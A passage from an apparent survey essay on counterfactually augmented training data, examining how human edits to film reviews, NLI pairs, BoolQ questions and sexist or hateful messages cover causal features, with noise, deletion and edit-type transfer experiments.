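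The independence assumption is doubtful. Editors tend to change the same conspicuous words, so their edits overlap more than independent edits would, and the true share is probably lower than the estimate. Unnecessary edits bias the estimate in the other direction by making the pool look larger than it is. More importantly, the estimate counts places without weighing the evidence in each. An editor who rewrites "the worst film I have ever seen" but leaves a complaint about the lighting may have changed few places but most of the evidence. The 41% therefore does not estimate *a*, the share of causal evidence in Joshi and He's equations.

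When one editor leaves a piece of evidence alone, how well it still predicts the label across the dataset depends on what other editors do with similar evidence. Kaushik and colleagues kept one revision per review, but hundreds of workers contributed. Suppose that editors reverse complaints about the acting in a share *q* of the reviews that contain them and leave the complaints alone in the rest. In the combined data, the correlation between such a complaint and the label is *q* times its original value. If *q* is 0.4, the correlation is weaker but still there. It disappears only if no editor changes complaints about the acting.

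A collection can therefore cover much more than any single edit in it, but only if different editors skip different things. The two workers' agreement was well above chance, which suggests that they shared some habits. A feature that every editor changes also keeps its full correlation with the label, so a model trained on the collection would still rely more on the words editors often change than on those they rarely change.

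### Favourite patterns and favourite words

Kaushik and colleagues also read through the revised reviews and picked out eight common patterns.

| Pattern | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting a fact as a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | "deep and realistic" | the same words in scare quotes, plus "who are they kidding?" |
| Inserting a modifier | "landscape" | "predictable landscape" |
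| Replacing a modifier | "captivating" | "mind numbing" |
| Inserting a phrase | "hardly any action" | adds "or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes" |
| Weakening with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Taking a different perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
| Changing the rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

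These edits are more inventive than swapping a few salient words, which was the worry. When an editor puts praise in scare quotes or adds "supposed to be", the praise stays in the review but the label becomes negative. A model has to use the context to classify such a review correctly. However, the list has no frequencies, so sarcasm might account for a fifth of the edits or for one in a hundred.

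Word counts are more precise but harder to interpret. When workers made negative reviews positive, the words they removed most often were "bad", "even", "worst", "waste" and "nothing", and the words they inserted most often were "great", "good", "best", "even" and "well". When they made positive reviews negative, "movie" and "film" were the top two words both removed and inserted. Seven of the ten words removed most often were also among the ten inserted most often, because workers who rewrote whole phrases took out ordinary words and put them back. The ten removed words include "great", "good" and "love", but "bad" is the only plainly negative word among the ten inserted. Perhaps people have more varied ways of making a review negative than of making one positive, or perhaps they rewrote longer phrases when making reviews negative.

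In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly single words predict the label when the human revisions are combined with the original reviews. A word's score is the number of standard deviations by which its split between positive and negative reviews differs from an even split. "Great" scored 19.4, "bad" 16.9, "worst" 16.7, "terrible" 15.4 and "boring" 15.1. If a positive word occurs in 1,000 reviews and scores 19.4, 81% of those reviews are positive. These words are causal features, so it is reasonable for them to predict the label, but it is a concern that so few of them provide so much of the predictive evidence.

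Dixit and colleagues compared these scores with those for edits by their own system, which finds related sentences in a large collection of text and uses the language model GPT-3 to work words from them into the review. With the machine edits, "great" scored 11.2 and "bad" 10.5, and the highest-scoring negative word was "unfortunately", at 12.3. They take this as a sign that the machine edits are more diverse. But when they checked 100 of the machine-edited reviews by hand, 41% had the wrong label. Wrong labels make every word look more evenly split between positive and negative reviews, so some of the difference would appear even if the machine had used the same words as the human editors.

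The edits for NLI covered a wider range of subjects. In the hypotheses, Kaushik and colleagues found that workers changed or removed actions, swapped one person or place for another, added details, introduced relationships between people, changed numbers, added or removed negation, or wrote something unrelated to the premise. In the premises, workers added or removed evidence, replaced people or objects, changed numbers, or made a description more abstract. Some of these edits depend on world knowledge. For example, one premise describes a man standing on a riverbank, who may or may not be fishing. The worker ruled out fishing by giving him only a camera.

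The SNLI edits have no small, distinctive vocabulary like that of the review edits. The most frequent words are "man", "woman", "sitting", "playing" and the names of colours, because SNLI consists of descriptions of everyday scenes. When workers edited the hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction, "no" and "inside" were among the ten words they inserted most. Neither the patterns nor the words show how many claims in a hypothesis the workers left unchanged.

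### Sorting edits by form

Joshi and He measured how often each type of edit occurs, using rules that a program can apply to every pair of texts. They took the rules from Polyjuice, a language model that Wu and colleagues built in 2021 to make controlled edits to sentences. The table gives their counts for the human edits to SNLI and to BoolQ's yes/no questions.

| Edit type | Rule | NLI | BoolQ |
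|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase replacement | Replaces a short phrase and leaves the rest of the sentence's grammatical structure intact | 2,760 (40%) | 1,866 (35%) |
| Word replacement | Replaces a few words with others of the same part of speech | 1,568 (23%) | 1,737 (33%) |
| Insertion | Only adds words or short phrases | 1,462 (21%) | 536 (10%) |
| Deletion | Only removes words or short phrases | 562 (8%) | 44 (1%) |
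| Number change | Changes a word that the program tags as a numeral | 344 (5%) | 414 (8%) |
| Negation | Adds, removes or changes a negating word | 200 (3%) | 683 (13%) |

The counts include both originals and revisions, so the percentages are a better guide than the totals. Word or phrase replacements make up 63% of the NLI examples and 68% of the BoolQ examples. In both datasets, two random examples share an edit type about 27% of the time, compared with 17% if all six types were equally common. By this measure, the edits are somewhat concentrated but still varied.

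The mix of edits differs between the datasets, probably because the tasks differ. Negation is more than four times as common in BoolQ as in NLI, since adding "not" to a BoolQ question usually turns a yes into a no. Deletions are rare in BoolQ, where the questions are short and may not make sense with a word removed. In NLI, removing a detail is an easy way to turn a neutral hypothesis into one that follows from the premise, as when a worker cut "while camping" from a sentence about a woman washing dishes in a river.

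The rules also leave out some edits. If each pair of texts has only one type, the NLI column could cover as few as 3,448 of the 6,664 revisions in the training data, about half. Dixit and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied the Polyjuice rules to machine-written edits. The rules assigned no type to 37% of GPT-3's NLI edits and 49% of those from Dixit and colleagues' own system. For short sentences from film reviews, the figures were 54% for Polyjuice's edits and 65% for their system's. Edits that make several changes at once are harder to classify, so a count of types is likely to underrepresent the unusual edits that matter most for diversity.

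Even a complete tally of edit types would describe grammar, not meaning. One SNLI premise mentions an older man with glasses, and its original hypothesis, that the man has no glasses, contradicts it. One revision makes the hypothesis true by removing the negation, and another makes it neutral by giving the man bifocals. Kaushik and colleagues class the first as negation and the second as added details, but both concern the man's glasses. A set of edits could therefore include every type and still address only one fact per sentence.

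The opposite problem is that edits of one type can change different facts. It is probably worst for phrase replacement, which Joshi and He call a broad category that covers other types, such as word replacement. Phrase replacement accounts for 40% of the NLI examples, and those edits might change hundreds of different causal features or a few dozen. This limits what we can conclude from experiments that train a model on one edit type and test it on another.

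Other measures of diversity are even less related to meaning. Dixit and colleagues used self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, to compare each revision with its original, and they counted a low score as diverse. Human revisions of film reviews scored 0.758, and their system's revisions scored 0.445. But this measures how much of the text changed. If an editor replaced every review with the same paragraph of praise, the score would be very low even though the edits had no variety.

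### Searching edits for kinds of words

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, used word lists to get closer to what the edits meant. They studied three collections of human edits: the film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues, sexist statements that trained crowd workers had made non-sexist, and messages that experts had changed from hateful to non-hateful or the reverse. For each pair, a program found the words that the editor had added or removed and looked them up in lists of emotion words, gender words, identity terms (including slurs), negations and hedges such as "maybe", counting an edit if at least one word matched.

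| Kind of word added or removed | Sentiment | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 98% | 18% | 55% |
| Gender | 11% | 79% | 21% |
| Identity | 3% | 15% | 23% |
| Negation | 75% | 10% | 16% |
| Hedge | 39% | 1% | 13% |

Edits are most clearly concentrated in the sexism data. A sexist statement usually has a target and a demeaning claim, and an editor can make it harmless by removing either. Most editors removed or replaced the target. In one example, the claim that females should not commentate on sport becomes a claim about AI. In another, printed in a later paper by Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, "a Woman's role" becomes "a coworker's role" and the rest of the message stays the same. The demeaning claim is also evidence of sexism, but in edits like these it remains in text labeled non-sexist. This closely resembles NLI, where an editor can also undo the label by breaking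 one of several conditions.

Workers edited the sexist statements in one direction only, so they never had to supply both a target and a claim. The hate-speech editors had to supply both when they made harmless messages hateful, which may partly explain why their edits are spread more evenly across the lists. They were also experts and made longer edits, which could also explain the difference.

The 98% for film reviews is not very surprising, because an editor can hardly turn a hostile review into a friendly one without changing at least one emotion word. The figure does not distinguish between an editor who changed all the emotion words and one who changed two out of twelve.

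Longer edits also match more lists because they contain more words. The percentages add up to 226% for sentiment and 123% for sexism, so the average review edit matches about 2.3 lists and the average sexism edit about 1.2. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) reports that human edits change 2.4 tokens on average for sexism and 6.7 for hate speech, while a film-review edit changes about 26. If one in every twenty changed words were a negation in all three tasks, 74% of the review edits, 12% of the sexism edits and 29% of the hate-speech edits would contain one. The reported shares are 75%, 10% and 16%. Edit length could therefore explain the large gap between reviews and sexism, though the hate-speech editors do seem to have used negation less than this rate predicts.

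In the 2021 paper, Sen and colleagues checked 100 random pairs by hand and found that the program, which relies on word lists, had categorised 89 correctly. The errors included misspelt slurs and what they call creative distancing. One editor had turned a hateful statement into a report of "awful graffiti" that contained the same statement, so the insult was intact but the message now reported it instead of making it. As with the Polyjuice rules, the edits that the program gets wrong tend to be the imaginative ones. Sen and colleagues also warn that word lists have limited recall.

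Like human annotators, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) tended to delete gender words when making sexist statements harmless in the 2023 comparison, even though it changed 11.6 tokens on average. Longer edits therefore don't necessarily involve different kinds of change. This tendency may come from the task itself, since removing the target is the easiest way to make a sexist statement non-sexist.

### Recording what stayed the same

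None of these measures counts the causal features that an editor left alone. Counting them requires listing the features before editing begins. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) made such a list for restaurant reviews in *CEBaB*: food, service, ambience and noise. They asked workers to change the reviewer's opinion of one aspect to positive, negative or unmentioned while keeping everything else the same. This expanded 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts. Five workers then judged each text aspect by aspect and rated it from one to five stars.

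An invented example in the paper shows what the aspect ratings add. A diner praises the lobster and the decor, complains about a rude waiter and gives four stars. If an editor changes the review to call the lobster terrible, the rating falls to two stars, although the praise for the decor is still there. An editor who only had to flip the label could stop there, but the aspect ratings let a researcher see that the decor still counted in the restaurant's favour. Changing the opinion of either the decor or the waiter moves the rating by one star. If these effects are additive, the edit to the lobster covers about half of the evidence in the review.

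Abraham and colleagues built *CEBaB* to evaluate methods for explaining what language models do, and its edits need not flip the overall verdict, so it tests minimal edits only indirectly. Its four aspects are also coarse, since praise for the lobster and criticism of the dessert both count as food. But the dataset shows that coverage can be measured when a short list of features accounts for most of the label. This is nearly true of restaurant reviews but not of NLI, where the relevant facts differ from one sentence pair to the next.

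These measurements all date from 2019 to 2023, and newer ones of human edits are hard to find. Recent work more often uses human edits as test material. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, for example, in-house annotators edited English texts by hand, and these texts served as unfamiliar test cases for models trained on machine-written edits.

### Where the habits come from

Instructions affect which change an editor thinks of first. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets, mostly for question answering, whose instructions showed workers sample items. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern among the samples. On average, this pattern occurred in 73% of the samples and about 61% of the items workers then wrote. In a set of questions about event duration, all three samples contained "how long", and so did 88%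 of the workers' questions.

People asking about duration would often say "how long" anyway, so Parmar and colleagues also ran a small trial. Ten graduate students in language processing wrote five questions for each of two tasks, using instructions either with or without samples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions with samples and 38% without. In the other task, which involved working out whom or what a passage refers to, "what is the name" appeared in 32% with samples and 8% without. Without samples, the number of distinct patterns rose from four to ten in the duration task and from five to nine in the other.

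Only ten people took part, and they wrote questions from scratch instead of editing texts to flip a label. The result still applies to editing to some extent, because editors also have many acceptable answers to choose from and little reason to look beyond the first. If the instructions for an NLI task show a contradiction made with "not", more workers will probably use "not". Adding more examples to the instructions may not prevent this. In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was even more common in the workers' items than in the examples, and the instructions for those datasets contained relatively many examples.

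The flat fee per revision may also affect how varied the edits are, but this is a guess without a comparison of payment schemes. Kaushik and colleagues paid every worker on the same terms, and Parmar and colleagues varied only the samples.

Instructions can also require variety. In *CONDAQA* (2022), a dataset for testing how well models understand negation, workers made three edits to each Wikipedia passage. They reworded a negated statement without changing its meaning, changed which part of the statement the negation applied to, and rewrote the passage so that the negated event did happen. Every passage therefore has the same three kinds of edit, whatever the worker's habits. The drawback is that any kind of edit the researchers did not think of will be missing from every passage.

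## Does the text that editors left alone still help decide the label?

Researchers can estimate coverage without a complete list of the causal features in each text. They destroy some of the words in the training texts and see what a model can learn from the rest. If edits cover nearly all the causal features, a model that learns only from the words that editors left alone should do badly on reviews of other products, so if it does well, the editors missed some causal features.

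### Deleting the edited words

In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the parts of the original film reviews that workers had edited, trained five models on the remaining text, and tested them on complete reviews.

| Model | Trained on complete reviews | Trained with edited parts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| ELMo | 81.9% | 50.3% |
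| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% | 60.2% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 49.2% |

Guessing would score 50%. With 488 test reviews, chance moves a score by about two points, so ELMo and BERT did no better than guessing and the other three models did slightly but clearly better. The edits affect only about a seventh of a typical review, yet deleting the edited parts removed most of what the models could learn, which suggests that the edits cover much of what decides the label. The remaining signal, worth eight to ten points, may not be causal evidence the editors missed. The test reviews were also about films, so a genre word would have helped the models as much as a complaint the editors missed.

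However, the models were trained on reviews with the edited parts deleted and then tested on complete reviews, which contain the kinds of words that had been removed from the training texts. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) shows that such a mismatch can lower accuracy. On NLI, RoBERTa lost accuracy when it was trained on complete texts and tested only on the words that people had highlighted as evidence for a label. It did significantly better when it was also trained on highlighted words alone. A fairer removal test would delete the edited parts from the test reviews too.

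Deletion may also leave misleading evidence behind. An editor who makes a negative review positive removes the criticism but can keep any praise. After the edited parts are deleted, that praise remains in a review labeled negative, just as leftover criticism remains in reviews labeled positive. A model could learn from these reviews that "great" indicates a negative review and then misread complete reviews, so the low scores would understate how much evidence the unedited text contains. Insertions have the opposite effect. When an editor changes "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", there is nothing in the original to delete, so "fantastic" stays in the positive review and the model can still learn from it.

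### Replacing words with noise

In their 2020 paper, Kaushik and colleagues took the original reviews and replaced, rather than deleted, a share of either the edited or the unedited words, using random words from the vocabulary. They trained models on the corrupted reviews, tested them on intact ones and averaged the results of five runs. If their linear model is right, corrupting the edited words should do the most harm on other kinds of review, because the classifier then relies more on shortcuts. Corrupting the unedited words might even help there.

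| Model | Test reviews | No noise | All edited words replaced | All unedited words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Films | 87.8% | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| | Amazon | 73.2% | 46.5% | 76.9% |
| | Yelp | 79.9% | 51.5% | 81.4% |
| Bi-LSTM | Films | 81.5% | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| | Amazon | 65.4% | 44.2% | 68.4% |
| | Yelp | 71.2% | 46.4% | 75.4% |
| BERT | Films | 87.4% | 69.0% | 71.3% |
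| | Amazon | 76.2% | 56.1% | 61.8% |
| | Yelp | 83.7% | 52.3% | 70.1% |

On Yelp, the support vector machine lost 28.4 points (28.7 in the paper's text) when random words replaced the edited words, and gained 1.5 points when they replaced the unedited ones. The Bi-LSTM also did better without the unedited words. BERT lost 31.4 points when the edited words were replaced and 13.6 when the unedited words were replaced.

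When the support vector machine could learn only from unedited text, it still classified 76.7% of film reviews correctly, but on Yelp it was close to guessing. The unedited text therefore helps to predict the label of film reviews, but in ways that don't carry over to Yelp. The model may have learned shortcuts, or it may have learned real evidence that applies only to films. A predictable plot, for example, counts against a film but is irrelevant to a restaurant. If editors routinely left complaints about plots alone, a model that ignored those complaints would do no worse on Yelp. The Yelp scores are therefore a better test of whether edits cover general praise and blame than of whether they cover everything that decides a film review's label.

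The gain of 1.5 points is also a net figure. Replacing the unedited words removes both the shortcuts, which hurt the model, and any neglected causal features, which help it. The result shows that the shortcuts did at least as much harm on Yelp as any neglected features did good, but the unedited words may still have included such features.

Results on the revised reviews hint that the text editors left alone still contains cues to the original label. A support vector machine trained only on unedited text got 17.1% of the revised reviews right, so it gave the other 83% the label of the original. Each revision shares its unedited text with its original, so this text must still carry strong traces of the original label after an editor has reversed it. Some of these traces will be words like "horror", and others may be real criticisms that the new praise outweighs.

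These figures also suggest that the removal scores are not a reliable guide to how little information about the label the unedited text contains. A support vector machine of this kind only weighs words, so deleting the edited words should affect it about as much as replacing them with random ones. Yet on film reviews it scored 57.8% after deletion and 76.7% after replacement. Neither paper explains the gap. The set-ups may have differed, since the 2020 paper gives 87.8% for the support vector machine without noise in one table and 80.0% in another, apparently after training on the same reviews.

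Replacing all the unedited words also corrupts about six times as many words as replacing all the edited ones, because the edits take up so little of each review. Replacing about 16% of the unedited words would corrupt as many words as the edits contain. Noise on that scale did not hurt BERT on Yelp, where it scored 85.4% with 10% of the unedited words replaced and 85.3% with 20%. Corrupting the edited words lowered its score to 52.3%, so the edited text matters far more per word.

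Kaushik and colleagues repeated the test with the words given the most weight by a Bi-LSTM's attention and did not find the same contrast. On Yelp, the support vector machine scored 75.9% without those words and 74.4% without the others. So not every selection of words produces the pattern seen for edited words, although the comparison depends partly on how many words each method selects.

### Why BERT lost 13.6 points

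BERT's drop in performance on Yelp is the best sign in these experiments that the unedited text contains evidence useful in other domains. BERT can use evidence that a support vector machine cannot, such as a "but" that gives one half of a sentence more weight than the other, or a negation several words away from the adjective it reverses. If editors left this kind of evidence alone, replacing it would lower BERT's performance but not the support vector machine's.

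Broken context could have the same effect. After full replacement, a training review consists of a couple of dozen meaningful words scattered among about 160 random ones. BERT was pretrained on fluent text and the test reviews were also fluent, so it may have done worse because it had to learn the task from nonsense, even if the unedited words contained no evidence. The meaning of an edited word also depends on its neighbors. If the editor changed only "captivating" in the original "hardly captivating", a random word replaces "hardly", and the negative phrase now looks positive.

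The way accuracy fell as the noise increased fits two explanations. On Yelp, BERT stayed at about 85% until 30% of the unedited words were random, then dropped to 78.3% at 50% and 70.1% at 100%. The text may have become too garbled to read, or the model may have lost evidence for the label. Reviews repeat themselves, so a model could lose many pieces of evidence before its accuracy fell. BERT showed a similar delay when the noise was in the edited words, scoring 80.2% on Yelp with half of them replaced. Carton and colleagues also found that the words people highlight in film reviews are highly redundant.

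A related experiment supports the broken-context explanation. Kaushik and colleagues ran the noise test on a second set of film reviews, in which annotators had highlighted evidence instead of editing it. Because these reviews are much longer, they used Longformer, a BERT-like model for long texts. Its accuracy on Yelp fell from 88.6% to 62.2% when noise replaced the highlighted words, and to 84.7% when noise replaced everything else. (The paper's text has a gain of 3.9 points for the second change, but its table shows a loss.) Carton and colleagues report that 11.3% of the text in these reviews was highlighted, so Longformer lost only 3.9 points after training on reviews in which almost nine in ten words were random.

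Annotators often highlighted whole phrases, such as "worst film since Johnny English", whereas an edit may change a single word. Highlighted words therefore keep more of their immediate context, which could explain why Longformer lost less than BERT. The annotators were not asked to mark all the evidence, so the highlights were not meant to be complete. The two experiments also used different models, reviews and ways of marking the text, so the comparison is only suggestive.

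BERT's starting score is also questionable. When Kaushik and colleagues used a different program to select words, replacing 10% of the selected words raised BERT's score on Yelp from 83.7% to 88.3%, and replacing 10% of the unselected words raised it to 88.0%. It is odd that so little noise helped this much in both cases. The score without noise may come from a less successful training run. If so, BERT's true losses are a few points larger than reported.

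### The NLI test used highlighted words

For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues used SNLI pairs in which annotators had highlighted the words that justified the label, rather than corrupting the words that editors had changed. The pairs came from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets with such highlights. Many pairs had only one or two highlighted words, too few for noise to increase gradually, so the researchers kept only pairs with at least ten. No neutral pair had that many, so the test covers only entailment and contradiction.

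The pairs they kept are unusual in having ten or more highlighted words. According to Carton and colleagues, the average pair in this dataset has 21.3 words, and annotators highlighted 5.0 of them. The instructions also asked annotators to mark every relevant word, whereas a typical NLI edit changes only about three words. A test on these pairs could therefore find almost no evidence in the unhighlighted text even if edits missed most of the evidence.

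Many of these pairs had more highlighted than unhighlighted words, so Kaushik and colleagues ran a second version on pairs where the two counts were within 30% of each other. The table shows how many points BERT lost when noise replaced either all the highlighted words or all the unhighlighted ones. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs from many kinds of writing, and its two test sets differ in whether their kinds of writing also appear in MultiNLI's own training data.

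| Test set | Ten or more highlighted: highlighted words replaced | Ten or more highlighted: others replaced | Similar numbers: highlighted words replaced | Similar numbers: others replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 19.7 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 15.1 |
| Revised premises | 21.3 | 2.3 | 15.4 | 4.4 |
| Revised hypotheses | 31.5 | 5.5 | 17.4 | 8.4 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 22.3 | 4.8 | 19.5 | 12.2 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 25.4 | 5.1 | 21.7 | 15.0 |

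In the first version, the unhighlighted words seem to matter little. In the second, BERT lost 12.2 and 15.0 points on MultiNLI without them, more than 60% of what it lost without the highlighted words. Broken context could again explain part of this drop. But the result does not support the idea that a few marked words contain nearly everything a model needs for NLI, even when annotators try to mark every relevant word.

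The contrast in the first version also doesn't show that people had found nearly all the evidence, because a fairly rough selection of important words is enough to produce it. *AutoCAD* (2022) repeats that version with words selected by a program, also keeping only pairs with more than nine selected words. The program's choices agreed only moderately with the human highlights, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy still fell much faster when noise replaced the selected words than when it replaced the others.

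### Sentences that turn on "but" and "so"

Fan and colleagues examined a model's mistakes to look for evidence it had failed to use. They trained RoBERTa on the original film reviews, with or without the human edits, and tested it on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. According to their analysis, the model trained with edits tended to misclassify sentences with a complicated structure. They give five examples that this model got wrong and the model trained only on originals got right.

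One example is "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". The sentence is positive because "but" gives the second half more weight. The model trained on originals gave the positive label a probability of 0.99, but the model trained with edits gave the negative label a probability of 0.52. Another example praises an issue movie "so honest and keenly observed that it doesn't feel like one". The model trained on originals gave the positive label a probability of 0.93, and the model trained with edits gave the negative label a probability of 0.79. The remaining examples include a sentence built on "if" and another on "so" and "that".

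Fan and colleagues attribute the errors to editors changing words such as "predictable" while leaving sentence structure alone, so that the model learns the words and ignores the structure. This explanation fits the possibility that BERT lost the same kind of evidence in the noise test. It fits less well with the edits that reversed praise by adding "supposed to be" or scare quotes, because training on those edits should push a model somewhat towards using context.

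Five examples chosen by the researchers cannot show how common such errors are. They leave out any sentences that only the model trained with edits got right, and in two of the five that model barely favoured the wrong label, at 0.51 and 0.52. Four of the five are positive sentences that it labelled negative. Fan and colleagues found the same imbalance among its errors across SST-2, and attribute it to a larger number of complicated positive sentences in that set. But a model with a slight overall bias towards the negative label would make many of the same mistakes, whatever it had learned about structure.

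The overall scores allow for only a small effect. RoBERTa scored 85.5% on SST-2 with the edits and 86.4% without them, while BERT scored 84.7% with them and 82.8% without. On Amazon and Yelp reviews, both models did better with the edits. A proper test of the explanation would compare the models on every sentence containing "but", "if" or "so ... that", and on similar sentences without those words.

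### Why reviews and sentence pairs differ

For sentiment, the tests suggest that human edits cover most of the evidence that carries over from film reviews to reviews of other things. Most of the support comes from the noise test, in which two of the three models did better on Yelp without the unedited words. The edits may miss evidence specific to films and evidence in sentence structure. Testing on Yelp would not reveal missed film-specific evidence, and the support for missed structural evidence is BERT's ambiguous loss and five chosen examples.

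For NLI, the tests provide almost no direct evidence about edits, because the removal test and the error analysis used only film reviews and the noise test used highlighted words rather than edits. The indirect evidence suggests that their coverage is narrower. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) trained one model to pick out the kind of words that annotators had highlighted, and another to classify a text from those words alone. If the discarded text is useless, the second model should perform just as well without it.

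With film reviews as training data, this was largely true. When given only the selected words, BERT rose from 78.1% to 92.3% on Amazon reviews and from 86.8% to 91.6% on Yelp. ELECTRA, another model from the same period, rose from 72.8% to 84.2% on Amazon and from 79.0% to 94.7% on Yelp. Both did slightly worse on Twitter posts. On NLI, ELECTRA fell by about nine points on one MultiNLI test set and about eleven on the other, while BERT was unchanged on the first and fell by about five points on the second. Some of these losses may come from poorly selected words, since the first model has to predict which words a person would have highlighted.

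Katakkar and colleagues also found that annotators had highlighted 21% of the distinct words in the film review training set at least once, and 80% of those in the NLI training set. The NLI figure is probably inflated, because the study used the same pairs as Kaushik and colleagues, which were selected for having many highlighted words. But their explanation for the gap does not depend on the exact figure. "Amazing" usually counts in a film's favor wherever it appears, so editors who change a limited set of such words can cover much of the evidence in any review. In NLI, almost any word can decide the label, depending on the sentence it is compared with, so changing the verb in one pair provides little evidence about the number in another.

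## Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

If a model learns little about numbers from edits to verbs, a model trained on one type of edit should do badly when another type decides the label. Joshi and He tested this by choosing which edits each model learned from, so they did not have to infer what the edits covered from the words that editors left unchanged.

### One edit type at a time

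For NLI, Joshi and He used the edits collected by Kaushik and colleagues to build three training sets, each with 700 original sentence pairs and 700 revisions of one type. Only word replacements, insertions and phrase replacements were common enough to train on. The baseline was 1,400 unedited pairs from SNLI. They trained RoBERTa on each set five times from different random starting points and averaged the scores.

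Each test set paired originals with revisions of a single type. A model that ignores the edit and gives both versions the same label gets at most half of the set right.

| Edit type in the test set | Test examples | Trained on unedited pairs | Trained on word replacements | Trained on insertions | Trained on phrase replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 406 | 75.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 77.1% |
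| Insertion | 376 | 74.9% | 68.6% | 79.3% | 76.4% |
| Phrase replacement | 640 | 76.8% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 75.3% |
| Number change | 206 | 74.4% | 69.9% | 66.3% | 71.3% |
| Negation | 80 | 69.3% | 66.0% | 55.0% | 66.8% |
| Deletion | 250 | 65.8% | 61.8% | 69.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions transferred worst to other edit types. The model trained on them scored 79.3% on insertions, 4.4 points above the baseline, but it scored 7.3 points below the baseline on word replacements and 14.3 below on negations. Training on word replacements improved the score on word replacements and lowered it on the other five types. The models trained on edits did worse than the baseline in 11 of the 15 comparisons on edit types absent from their training data.

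Training on phrase replacements transferred much better. The model beat the baseline on word replacements, insertions and deletions, which Joshi and He attribute to the breadth of the phrase replacement category. But breadth doesn't explain why the same model scored 1.5 points below the baseline on phrase replacements, the only type it was trained on.

Training on insertions also improved performance on deletions by 4.0 points. This makes sense because a deletion is an insertion in reverse, so both require the model to compare a shorter sentence with a longer one.

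Joshi and He used a different design for BoolQ because models trained only on the edited data did no better than guessing. They kept the training set at 9,427 questions but replaced some of the originals so that 683 questions came from one edit type. They trained the baseline model on 9,427 unedited questions.

| Edit type in the test set | Test examples | Trained on unedited questions | With word replacements | With negations | With phrase replacements |
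|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 314 | 65.8% | 77.4% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| Phrase replacement | 332 | 69.0% | 80.8% | 66.7% | 75.6% |
| Negation | 268 | 62.6% | 64.3% | 72.9% | 64.9% |
| Number change | 80 | 61.0% | 70.8% | 61.8% | 70.0% |
| Insertion | 118 | 57.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% | 64.9% |

In these results, however, models trained on one type of edit beat the baseline in 10 of the 12 comparisons on unseen types. Training on word replacements improved the score on every other type, by 11.8 points on phrase replacements, nearly 10 on number changes and insertions, and 1.7 on negations, though this last margin is smaller than the variation between runs. On phrase replacements, it scored 5.2 points higher than training on phrase replacements themselves. Only training on negations lowered any scores, by 2.6 points on word replacements and 2.2 on phrase replacements.

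The low baseline may explain much of the gain. It scored between 57% and 69%, compared with the 50% a model would score by giving the same answer to both versions of every question. A model that is often insensitive to small changes in a question can learn something from almost any edit. The NLI baseline scored between 66% and 77% on a task with three labels, so it was probably already more sensitive to such changes.

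### Fresh samples and smaller doses

The NLI losses depend heavily on which unedited pairs went into the baseline. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, the baseline's average score fell on every edit type, by as much as 5.2 points on number changes. They also ran a version with 7,000 training examples, of which 10% were revisions of one type and the rest were unedited pairs, including the originals of those revisions. The table shows each model's difference from the baseline in points.

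| Edit type in the test set | Word replacements, 1,400 examples | Insertions, 1,400 examples | Phrase replacements, 1,400 examples | Word replacements, 7,000 examples | Insertions, 7,000 examples | Phrase replacements, 7,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | +6.8 | −4.0 | +2.2 | +3.6 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Insertion | +2.7 | +7.6 | +5.2 | −0.8 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Phrase replacement | +1.1 | −2.1 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
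| Number change | +3.3 | −1.0 | +1.7 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Negation | +2.0 | −9.0 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Deletion | +3.4 | +5.2 | +6.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +3.0 |

With fresh samples, the models trained on word replacements and phrase replacements scored above the baseline on all six types. Several of these margins are within the variation between samples, but there is no sign that training on either type does harm. Training on insertions still lowered scores, especially on negations. Joshi and He write that most of their trends hold across samples. The advantage on a model's own edit type does hold, but only the insertion results still support the finding that training on edits can be worse than training on unedited text when the model is tested on other types.

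The experiments do not establish the particular failure described in the paper's pizza example, in which a model that learns from changed verbs neglects numbers. The closest test is to train on word replacements and test on number changes. Training on these edits lowered the score by 4.5 points in the main experiment, raised it by 3.3 points with fresh samples and made almost no difference with the larger training set.

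Training on insertions may also do harm by teaching the model a shortcut. Adding "tall" to "the man is digging the ground" can turn an entailed hypothesis into a neutral one, because the premise may not mention his height. A model trained only on insertions could learn that extra words mean "neutral", and this rule fails when the extra word is "not". Joshi and He do not report which wrong labels the model predicted, so it may have learned this shortcut, or it may have failed to learn the effect of negation. The negation test also has only 80 examples, so a difference of nine points is about seven answers.

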